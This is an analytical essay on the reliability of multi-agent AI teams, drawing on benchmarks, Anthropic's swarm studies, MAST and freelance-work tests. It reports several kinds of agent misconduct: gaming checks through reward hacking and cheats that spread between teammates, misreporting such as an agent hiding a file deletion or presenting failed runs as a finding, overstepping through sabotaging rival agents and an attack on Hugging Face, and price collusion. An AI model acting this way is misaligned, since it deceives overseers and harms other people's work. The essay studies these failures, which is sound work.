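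An average success rate of 87% is good, but if every attempt had the same 13% risk of failure, the team would get eight in a row right only about a third of the time. An error message can alert an agent to a malformed input file, but if the agent chooses an unsuitable approximation, the software may run without errors and return a precise but wrong number. Someone can catch that mistake in an exercise with a known answer, but a chemist doing new research has no such answer to check against.

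Business processes with fixed rules ought to be another promising area, but it's hard to find a live deployment of an agent team with a published error rate. This may be because so few companies outside coding build such teams, as Reid and colleagues found. The nearest substitute is Santos's VAT experiment, in which even the best teams got about one ruling in six wrong. A firm could still use such a team to prepare drafts, but someone would need to check them, and the cost of checking might cancel out much of the saving.

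### What the successes share

The Fermat agents had to write thousands of definitions and lemmas that nobody had listed for them, so the mathematical projects weren't narrow in the sense of having all the relevant objects and rules settled in advance. But people had chosen an exact goal for the agents, who could run a check as often as they liked while working. Carlini's agents had a similar goal and check, but the teams in TeamBench had no such access to a check.

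Proof checking and compiling are also deterministic, so these cases can't separate the benefit of determinism from the benefit of a good check. None of them includes a proper single-agent baseline, so a working product doesn't show that a team was the best way to make it.

The large projects also needed a way to stop agents from interfering with each other. The Fermat team failed without one, 16 compiler agents got stuck on the same bug, and Cursor's first design left most of its agents waiting. In all three cases, the same kind of agents did much better after people changed how the agents shared the work, so the early failures were more likely due to bad organisation than to a lack of ability.

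### One discovery and dependable repetition

Companies seldom publish their failures. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent the same amount on and failed to solve.

The Navier–Stokes effort is more informative because OpenAI described what else it tried. It started agents on all six open Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, and solved one. A lab with a 20% chance of solving each of six problems has a 74% chance of solving at least one, but only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of solving all six. OpenAI also improved its odds by moving agents to the problem that looked most promising. That is an excellent strategy for making a discovery, but a firm that has to complete every job its customers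 send can't use it.

Larger samples give a better idea of how often current models succeed. OpenAI's October release came from about 4,000 problems and contained 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved about 9% of them. Many were presumably very hard, so this is an impressive result for mathematics, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in routine work such as payroll. In February, OpenAI had tried all ten problems in First Proof, a set chosen by outside mathematicians, and solved five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. A fixed set makes it much harder to report only the successes, although that test used a single model with some help from experts.

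Some evidence suggests the discoveries weren't just luck. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both found a way to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day. After OpenAI disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, Anthropic employees reported that their Claude Mythos model could do it too, often by a different route. The Decoder describes a set-up in which separate copies of the model worked on the problem, one copy summarised their ideas, and further copies continued from the summary. Anthropic's team already knew the conjecture was false, which removes half the difficulty. Still, a result that two labs can produce is more likely to reflect a lasting ability than one that appeared once among thousands of attempts.

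Mathematicians don't need this kind of repetition, because one correct proof is enough to establish a theorem. With a good enough check, even a team that usually fails can be useful, since the check exposes its failures before anyone acts on them. A firm with such a check could promise never to deliver a wrong answer, but it couldn't guarantee an answer by a deadline.

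## What happens when agent teams get open-ended work?

No proof checker can decide whether a game is fun or a scientific interpretation is sound. The most direct evidence on how teams handle such work comes from Anthropic's August 2026 study, in which researchers gave large groups of Claude agents two jobs. One was to find security flaws in software, where a program can confirm much of what an agent reports, and the other was to design a game.

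### Searching for security flaws

The researchers started 45 agents with the same prompt, which asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all of them shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each reported flaw was valid and new. For comparison, the researchers also ran agents that worked alone on different sections of the code, a method Anthropic already uses to scan software. With Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

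| | Coordinated swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |
| Tokens per flaw, core directories only | About 200,000 | About 310,000 |

Within each project's core directories, Anthropic considers the swarm and the independent agents comparable in tokens per flaw. The swarm looks three times as efficient overall, but it could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in the core directories. Roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories.

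The swarm still does somewhat better in the last row of the table, even though that row includes all of its tokens but only half of its findings. But "roughly half" is imprecise, and chance alone could move a count of 21 by as much as nine in either direction.

Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent that reads the right piece of code can find a flaw there without help, which would explain why talking to each other helped the agents so little. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where attackers have to act before defenders respond and may need to combine several weaknesses.

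The swarm gained mostly from being free to choose where to look. Its agents built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw and concentrated on code that seemed likely to contain them. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. That may be right, but testing it would require giving the independent agents the same freedom to search everywhere.

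The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If both methods had picked flaws at random from the same pool, the core directories would contain about 230 (133 × 21 / 12). The true number is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws first. The swarm found many flaws, but a firm couldn't rely on it to find them all.

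### Designing a game

Anthropic also asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create an open-world fantasy game that people could play as text in a web browser. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. The researchers tried three ways of organising the work:

- The basic prompt told agents to form teams and work together.
- Another prompt prescribed the teams, such as programmers, artistic directors and playtesters.
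- A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

The choice of prompt made little difference, and the games were consistently bad. They ran at the wrong speed for human players, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic says this is because models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction.

Anthropic didn't publish ratings of the games, so some may have been much better than others. But a person would probably notice these basic faults within minutes. An agent can read a screenful of text almost instantly and never gets bored, which might make it a poor judge of a game's pace.

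The researchers did measure how well the agents worked together. Their first measure was the share of pull requests that the swarm merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, and merging it makes it part of the main version. The other measure was code sharing, which captures how much an agent works on files that other agents also write. If an agent wrote a share $a_f$ of file f, its score is

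$$\frac{\sum_f a_f\,(1-a_f)}{\sum_f a_f}.$$

An agent that wrote all of one file and a tenth of another scores about 0.08 because it mostly worked alone, while one that wrote a tenth of each of several files scores 0.9.

The five models differed sharply on these measures. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often changed the same files in conflicting ways and then abandoned the changes. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and merged few of them, and the merged share fell steeply as these swarms grew. That's not too surprising, since the number of pairs of agents that could get in each other's way rises from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

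Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by working separately. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared work.

By these figures, Sonnet 5's swarm coordinated best, but its games were bad too, which suggests that poor coordination wasn't the main problem. However, a swarm could get a perfect merge rate by merging every change without reading it, whether or not the changes improved the game, so Sonnet 5's teamwork may have been weaker than the figures suggest.

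### Dependence or the missing check?

These two jobs differ in how much the agents depend on each other as well as in how easily the work can be checked, so they don't show on their own that open-ended work is what makes teams fail. An agent that misses a security flaw does no harm to the others, but one that changes a game's combat rules can break the monsters, weapons and quests that others are building.

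Two more projects help to separate these explanations. Nicholas Carlini built a compiler with 16 agents, and Anthropic's study included a writers' workshop where agents wrote short fiction and criticised each other's stories.

| | Agents can mostly work separately | Agents depend on each other's work |
|---|---|---|
| **A program can check much of the work** | Security flaws: many valid findings | Compiler: mostly working, after Carlini changed how the agents divided the job |
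| **People have to judge the work** | Short stories: repeated ideas | Fantasy game: consistently poor |

The compiler agents got in each other's way at first, so dependence between agents causes trouble, but they ended up with a mostly working compiler. The writers barely depended on each other, yet they kept having the same ideas. This suggests that the games suffered more from the lack of a good check than from dependence.

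That conclusion is fairly tentative because Carlini's agents were copying a well-understood kind of program and Anthropic didn't publish ratings of the stories. A more convincing test would give the same swarm two versions of one project, such as a game with a detailed specification and tests, and a game where the agents had to decide what would be fun.

### Many agents with the same idea

In the writers' workshop, several agents in separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Anthropic saw the same conformity elsewhere:

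- In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".
- When a swarm's agents each had to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself.
- Agents sharing a system with limited capacity all sent rapid, repeated requests to get their jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

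Copies of a model with similar instructions tend to make similar choices, even when there are countless options. Much of the reason for using 50 agents on creative work is to get different ideas, so if they all write about cartographers, they provide little more than one agent would.

Letting agents talk to each other doesn't necessarily fix this. The agents building ray tracers and compilers could message each other, but those with similar projects still failed in similar ways. Giving each agent a different starting point might work better. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models.

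Similarity can also help agents cooperate when they shouldn't. In a pricing game, three to eight agents acted as rival sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even when they couldn't send messages, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny.

Agents may also use other agents' behaviour to justify their own. Anderson reports that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. But the agents used a message board that they were unlikely to find unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may only have given them an excuse.

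### Facts that only one agent knows

Psychologists study group decisions with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option, while facts held by individual members show that another option is better. In a hiring decision, for example, every member might know that a candidate gave an excellent interview, but only one might know that the candidate invented a reference.

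Anthropic gave such decisions to groups of four agents, who discussed two options and then voted. It ran 400 discussions per model:

| Decision-maker | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Four Mythos 5 agents | About 85% |
| Four agents of any other model tested | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |
| One agent with all the facts | Near 100% |

Most of these groups would have done better by choosing at random, which would have been right half the time. The facts all the agents shared favored the wrong option, and the agents with crucial information either didn't mention it or didn't insist on it once the others had agreed.

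The team is clearly at fault here, because there are only two possible answers and a single agent with all the facts almost always finds the right one. Unlike the teams in Heng's experiments, where no agent had one of the facts, these teams had all the information they needed and failed to use it.

A natural remedy is to have all the agents write down the information they have and let one agent decide, which should work when the facts are few and obviously relevant. On a large, open-ended project, the agents may have far too much information to pass on in full, and they may fail to identify which details will matter. A programmer agent might find that saving the game takes 20 seconds but not tell the agent designing a level in which players die every half minute.

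Agents that were more willing to trust a lone colleague would also be easier to deceive. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four others, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could in principle identify the liar from contradictions. As that rate rose, Mythos 5 still made the right choice about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

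An agent that distrusts everyone would resist a liar but also ignore a colleague who has a crucial fact. Human groups decide whom to believe in a particular case through means such as reputations and courts, and Anthropic argues that agents need something similar.

Teams can also fail because their instructions conflict. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Agents on every model sabotaged their rivals. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A rewritten program is quite easy to test, but the agents couldn't have used tests of the finished code to decide which language to use.

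### Calculation and interpretation in science

A research project includes some work that others can reproduce exactly and some that takes judgement, so it allows a comparison within one team. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe a system that receives a dataset and a broad research goal, then works for up to 12 hours. It runs in cycles:

1. Up to ten agents analyse the data or search the scientific literature in parallel.
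2. The system adds summaries of their results to a shared, structured record.
3. It uses this record to choose the next tasks.
4. When the system judges that it has met the goal, it writes three or four reports, with code or a publication cited for every statement.

An average run includes about 200 agent sessions, 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers.

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that the system had cited. They did their own analysis or literature search and marked each statement as supported or refuted. The published percentages match the following counts:

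| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The system was much less accurate when it had to interpret its results. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

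In one of its discoveries, for example, the system analyzed measurements of chemicals in the brains of mice, some of which had cooled down in a way that protected them from brain injury. It correctly calculated that cooling had the greatest effect on nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which closely matched an analysis that human researchers hadn't yet published. The system then concluded that the brain was recycling old nucleotides rather than making new ones. The data couldn't fully support this conclusion because they only showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that settling the question would take measurements over time.

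The evaluation had no single-agent baseline, so a single agent might have interpreted the results just as badly. The system is also a year old. But even though the overall goal was open-ended, the pattern fits the claim that teams do better when someone can check the work.

A system that is wrong about one statement in five can still be useful to scientists who treat its reports as leads to investigate. Scientists who worked with the system estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own research, and that longer runs produced more valuable findings. But the reports need checking, because ten statements picked at random would all be right only about 10% of the time.

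### Do single agents fail at the same work?

Single agents also handle open-ended work less well than clearly defined work, so teams aren't the whole problem. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested individual models on work that people do at Epoch AI, a research institute. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

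The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. They generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a chart with too much information. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models.

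The mistake in the chart resembles the problems with the teams' game interfaces, and the mistake in the experiment resembles the teams' weaker interpretations in *Kosmos*. Every output would have needed revision if an employee had submitted it, so Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure.

The pattern also predates today's large teams. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that single agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. Training may partly explain this. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as suggesting that agents do so well on the programming benchmark MirrorCode because its tasks have precise, checkable specifications, or because AI companies already train models on similar tasks. A team of agents running on the same model would inherit the gaps in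 its training.

The fantasy games' problems probably come mostly from the models' poor judgement rather than from the use of a team. This is an inference, because the study has no single-agent baseline for the game. One agent with the same total budget might have made a smaller, more coherent game that people could learn to play.

### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on a much wider range of work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video animation and game development, which took professionals over 6,000 hours in total, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare each AI submission with the professional's, and the headline score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good.

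When the benchmark appeared in late 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these newer scores:

| Model | Projects at or above the professional's standard |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
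| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is very fast progress, and it shows that AI can do some of this work, but not reliably. A client who gave Fable 5.2 two of these projects, picked at random, would get acceptable work on both only about one time in six.

These projects are also less open-ended than much professional work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Each comes with a brief and the necessary files, so the agent doesn't have to find out what the client wants over weeks of conversation.

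The results don't cleanly separate single agents from teams either. In its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety used one agent to do the work and another to criticise it as a demanding client would, which makes them a team by the usual definition. The worker revised until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The organisation found that the critic improved results because workers tended to overrate their own output. But it published no scores for runs without the critic, so it's unclear how much the second agent helped.

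An AI critic is much less reliable than a mechanical check. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, although its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in design software and inspect it, which current agents often do badly.

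The Center for AI Safety also found that success didn't depend much on how long a project had taken the professional. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes but struggle to transcribe music, even though transcription is a much narrower task and often has a mostly correct answer. So the narrowness of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it, alone or in a team.

### What newer models can do

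Newer models have improved on most of the problems in Anthropic's study. They merge more of their changes, notice more lies and settle more conflicts peacefully. The improvement is especially large on hidden-profile tasks, where Mythos 5 was the only model whose groups usually chose correctly. But more capable models don't always cooperate better. Mythos models often locked other agents out before making peace with them.

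Agents are also improving quickly at checkable work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, compared with 11 days for the agents in August. Progress on open-ended work therefore doesn't mean the gap between the two is closing.

Some recent creative work is much better than the swarms' games. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked Fable 5.2 to make the most impressive thing it could for his readers, and it produced a video in one attempt, without feedback. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) rated the video's creativity and judgement at about the level of a human expert, but he also found important areas where the model still fell well behind people. A single video can't show that the model would succeed every time, and such an open request lets it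 choose something it does well.

Meeting someone else's standards is a harder test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated Epoch's test with six models, including these two, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch had removed a simpler task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now uses AI to partly automate that work.

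## Why do teams still fail at narrow tasks that can be checked?

Agent teams have also failed at jobs much simpler than designing a fantasy game, such as programming noughts and crosses. The result may fail the check, or it may pass and still be wrong because the check was incomplete.

### The failures in MAST

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) catalogued failures in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They collected 1,642 traces, full records of a team's messages and actions, from seven open-source frameworks. Half came from programming tasks and a quarter from mathematics. Most of the rest were multiple-choice questions or searches for a short factual answer, so a program could in principle check nearly all of this work. The programming tasks were mostly familiar games and utilities, such as chess and Sudoku, which Cemri and colleagues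 chose because they were fairly easy.

Between 41% and 86.7% of runs failed, depending on the framework. These rates can't be used to rank the frameworks, which mostly did different tasks, but ChatDev and MetaGPT attempted the same 30 programs. Both simulate a software company, with agents playing roles such as programmer and tester. The published breakdown implies that ChatDev failed on 20 of the programs and MetaGPT on 18. Manus, a commercial product that may also use several agents, failed on 40%.

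To build the catalogue, six experts read 150 traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, and noted whatever went wrong. Three of them then labelled 15 traces separately, five at a time, and revised the definitions after each round. They eventually reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. When given some of the experts' labels as examples, it agreed with them at a kappa of 0.77 and found about three-quarters of the failures they had marked.

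The result is a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning, drifting off the task, guessing instead of asking |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly, checking too little, stopping too early |

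A single agent can also fail in many of these ways, such as by repeating a step or acting against its own reasoning. Failures that only a team can have, such as withholding information (0.85%) and ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), were rare. The labels also don't establish why a run failed. Incorrect verification appeared in 2 of ChatDev's 10 successful runs and 5 of its 20 failed ones, which is almost the same rate.

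The verification failures show that a team can fail at a task a program could check because no agent runs the check. One ChatDev team wrote a chess program that compiled and passed several rounds of review, but it had serious bugs because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess, which are completely precise.

### What the repairs achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems. One of them, ChatDev, originally produced 8 working programs out of 32. Clearer roles, with senior agents always getting the last word, raised this to 11. When the team instead had to keep revising until the agent playing chief technology officer was satisfied with the reviews, it produced 13. That improvement of five programs, or 15.6 percentage points, could easily be due to chance.

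In the other system, agents worked on 200 school mathematics problems. With GPT-4, clearer instructions that included a verification step raised the score from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among three specialised agents raised it only to 85.5%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. With GPT-4o, both changes brought the score to about 89%.

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organise the team, and that better models alone won't fix them. Their data partly support this. When both ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, ChatDev's agents failed to recognise when to stop in 94 of 100 runs and MetaGPT's in only 3, although MetaGPT's stopped too early in 47. But the model clearly matters too. When MetaGPT ran on CodeLlama, a much weaker model, the number of runs in which its agents failed to recognise when to stop rose from 3 to 76.

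The study is now mostly of historical interest because its main models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer agents that can write a C compiler are unlikely to struggle with noughts and crosses. Poor verification has persisted in newer models. The verifier agents in TeamBench ran on such models and still approved about half of the work that failed a hidden test.

### Code that works but isn't good enough

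Code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the project. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure this. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives an informal request and the existing code. The marking covers whether the new code works, reuses what is already there, follows the project's conventions and comes with tests that would catch real bugs. A solution that misses any blocking requirement scores zero.

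Claude Opus 5.5 led at the launch in October with 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores understate the share of solutions that were acceptable, possibly by a good deal, because a solution that meets every blocking requirement can still lose marks elsewhere.

A careful programmer would infer many of the requirements. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the code when a parallel part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the first part has followed the request exactly, and a test written from the request would pass.

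It's hard to tell how much of the low score comes from such unstated requirements. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 89.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which is graded by programs, and 53.3% on an earlier version of FrontierCode. The gap may partly reflect the difference between passing tests and doing acceptable work, but difficulty alone could explain most of it. The same model scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4, a harder successor to 2.1, and the example task that Cognition quotes from it states its requirements in great detail. It would be better to grade the same solutions twice, once with ordinary tests and once by the maintainers' standards.

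FrontierCode also tests agents working alone. In a team, a reviewer agent could catch such omissions only if it knew or could work out what the maintainers wanted.

### A refund that passes every test

Dividing the work can make a gap in the specification harder to notice. Suppose an online shop gives a team of three agents a specification with two rules. A voucher takes £20 off any order of £100 or more, and a customer who returns an item gets its price back.

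One agent writes the voucher code, and its test passes because a £100 order with a voucher costs £80. Another writes the returns code, and its test passes because returning a £60 coat refunds £60. A third agent compares each part with its rule and approves both.

A customer then buys the £60 coat and a £40 scarf, pays £80 after a voucher discount, and returns both. The shop refunds £100, so the customer gains £20 and can do it again.

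Each agent did its own part correctly. The missing rule is about how the two parts interact, so neither agent's part included it. A single agent could make the same mistake, but it would have a better chance of noticing, because it would have written both pieces of code.

The shop can add a rule that refunds must never exceed what the customer paid, and a program can easily check it. Returning both items now pays back £80. But a customer who returns only the coat still gets £60 back, and ends up with a £40 scarf for £20. Whether that is wrong depends on what the shop wants:

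| Rule when the customer returns only the coat | Refund | Final cost of the scarf |
|---|---|---|
| Refund the full price, up to the amount paid | £60 | £20 |
| Cancel the voucher, since the order is now under £100 | £40 | £40 |
| Spread the voucher over both items | £48 | £32 |

A program can enforce any of these rules, but someone has to choose one. The team could have asked which rule to use, and guessing instead of asking is a common failure in MAST.

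### Tools that work only once

An agent can also pass a check by producing something that works for little beyond the example it was given. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied agents that write their own tools, such as a program that decodes an unusual file format, and keep them for later tasks. During each session, automatic checks examined the agents' answers but not the tools. The researchers later ran each of the 222 tools on 10 to 22 inputs that the agent had never seen, and 215 of the tools got every input wrong. Versions written by hand passed all the tests, so the inputs weren't impossibly hard.

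That figure overstates how often accepted work was bad. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and completed only about a third of the tasks that had checks. An agent that made no tools did about as well, so many of the faulty tools may never have contributed to an accepted answer. The problem is clearer in a separate trial with a larger Claude model, where the agent completed 95% of the tasks in one session using a decoding tool that failed on all 12 unseen inputs.

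These were single agents, but faulty tools could do more damage in a team, where other agents might build on them without knowing how little they had been tested. The Fermat agents could safely use each other's lemmas because Lean had checked them, but a tool that has worked on one file isn't guaranteed to work on others.

### Cheating on the check

In other cases, an agent passes the check by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent might find the answer somewhere it wasn't supposed to look, interfere with the scoring program, or write code that works only on the test cases. It can also reach the stated goal by harming something the check doesn't cover. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had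 to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. A check that measured only free space would have counted this as a success.

This behaviour is common in tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has found it in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. How often it happens depends heavily on the model. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes 25 scenarios for measuring cheating on ordinary tasks. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives 8.0% for a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon.

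Those rates are for single agents. If ten agents each had an independent 8% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be 57%. If each had a 0.8% chance, it would be about 8%.

But agents in a team aren't independent, because they can copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, including agents on models that rarely cheated alone.

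Rejecting the cheat gave little protection. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected one. The cheating also carried over to new problems. When given a new task and an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

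The emphasis on passing visible tests may have encouraged cheating, so it could be less common in ordinary work. But the comparisons between groups are strong evidence that sharing work can make a team less reliable than its members are alone. Keeping rejected submissions out of the shared record might help, though the agents would then lose the chance to learn from each other's honest mistakes.

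### Can better specifications fix this?

Someone who believes that teams are reliable on narrow, checkable tasks could reply that most of these failures come from faults in the specification or the check, which people can fix. The shop should have written down its refund policy, and whoever set up the storage task should have told the agent to leave other teams' files alone.

This is partly right, as Carlini's repeated repairs to the compiler tests showed. A repair can also last, because the shop can reuse its refund rule whenever it changes the software.

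However, writing a complete specification is a lot of work even for experts. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the final reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, and Cognition reports that its reviews often found subtle problems in the accepted changes. If maintainers miss such problems in their own projects, a customer who writes a two-line request will miss more.

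People can also write rules only for problems they have thought of. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that more capable models may get better at finding new ways to cheat. But GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the newest models in Gray Swan's tests, has the lowest rate of cheating, so this isn't inevitable. Every model there faced the same scenarios, so the large differences between them must come largely from the models rather than the wording of the tasks. A firm worried about cheating may therefore reduce it more by choosing a different model than by rewriting the specification.

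Some failures would remain even with a perfect specification. When a ChatDev user asked for a word game that didn't rely on a fixed list of words, the team still used a fixed list. Teams also did much worse than a single agent at crafting items in Minecraft, even though the task has an exact goal and an exact check.

The reply can also make the claim impossible to test, because if every bad result that passes a check is blamed on the specification, no such result could count against the claim. A more defensible version is that people can rely on a result that passes a check if the check covers everything they care about and the agents can't tamper with it. But that is as true of a single agent's work, and a team could meet this standard while failing the check nine times out of ten.

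## Can open-ended work be made checkable?

Open-ended work seldom comes with a way to check the result, so somebody has to build one. But some work seems more open-ended than it is because the agent lacks information that a person could have supplied.

### Openness as a matter of degree

Xu and colleagues replace the split between narrow and open-ended tasks with a scale of how much the agent has to discover as it works, which they call work openness. Suppose a manager wants an agent to update a business report after a data revision. If the manager names the revised spreadsheet, the agent has little to discover. Otherwise it has to find out which spreadsheet feeds the report, who owns it and whether it has permission to open it.

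A manager can therefore make a task less open by answering a few questions in advance. But even an open task can be easy to check. In one of the survey's examples, a customer asks a bank's agent to unlock a card. The agent has to find the relevant policy and discover a security hold, which means it can't unlock the card and must offer to pass the case to the security team. The agent has to investigate to learn this, but a program could easily check whether the card is still locked.

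The scale doesn't help with unclear standards of quality. For open-ended professional work, Xu and colleagues still treat expert judgement as the reference.

### Cutting a task into exact checks

Many office jobs leave traces that a program can read. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used these traces to build 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. For each application, an agent wrote a program that inspects its files, settings and databases. A model then proposed realistic user goals, and the system turned each goal into exact checks, averaging 6.9 per task. GPT-5.4 passed 88.4% of the checks on an average task but passed every check on only 68.3% of tasks.

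Suppose the task is to draw a flowchart of how a shop handles orders. A program can confirm that the file contains an arrow and boxes labelled "Payment" and "Dispatch", but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the two boxes correctly. Wei and colleagues give this kind of diagram, along with layout and alignment, as an example of what their programs couldn't check reliably. They excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark because each had at least one such criterion.

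Seventeen out of 1,000 doesn't mean that programs can check 98% of office work, because models invented the tasks and the system favoured those with results that a program could inspect. A flowchart can also pass every check and still confuse the staff who have to follow it.

### Grading against a list of criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader can judge one at a time. Experts can write criteria for qualities that no program can measure, but this takes a lot of their time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

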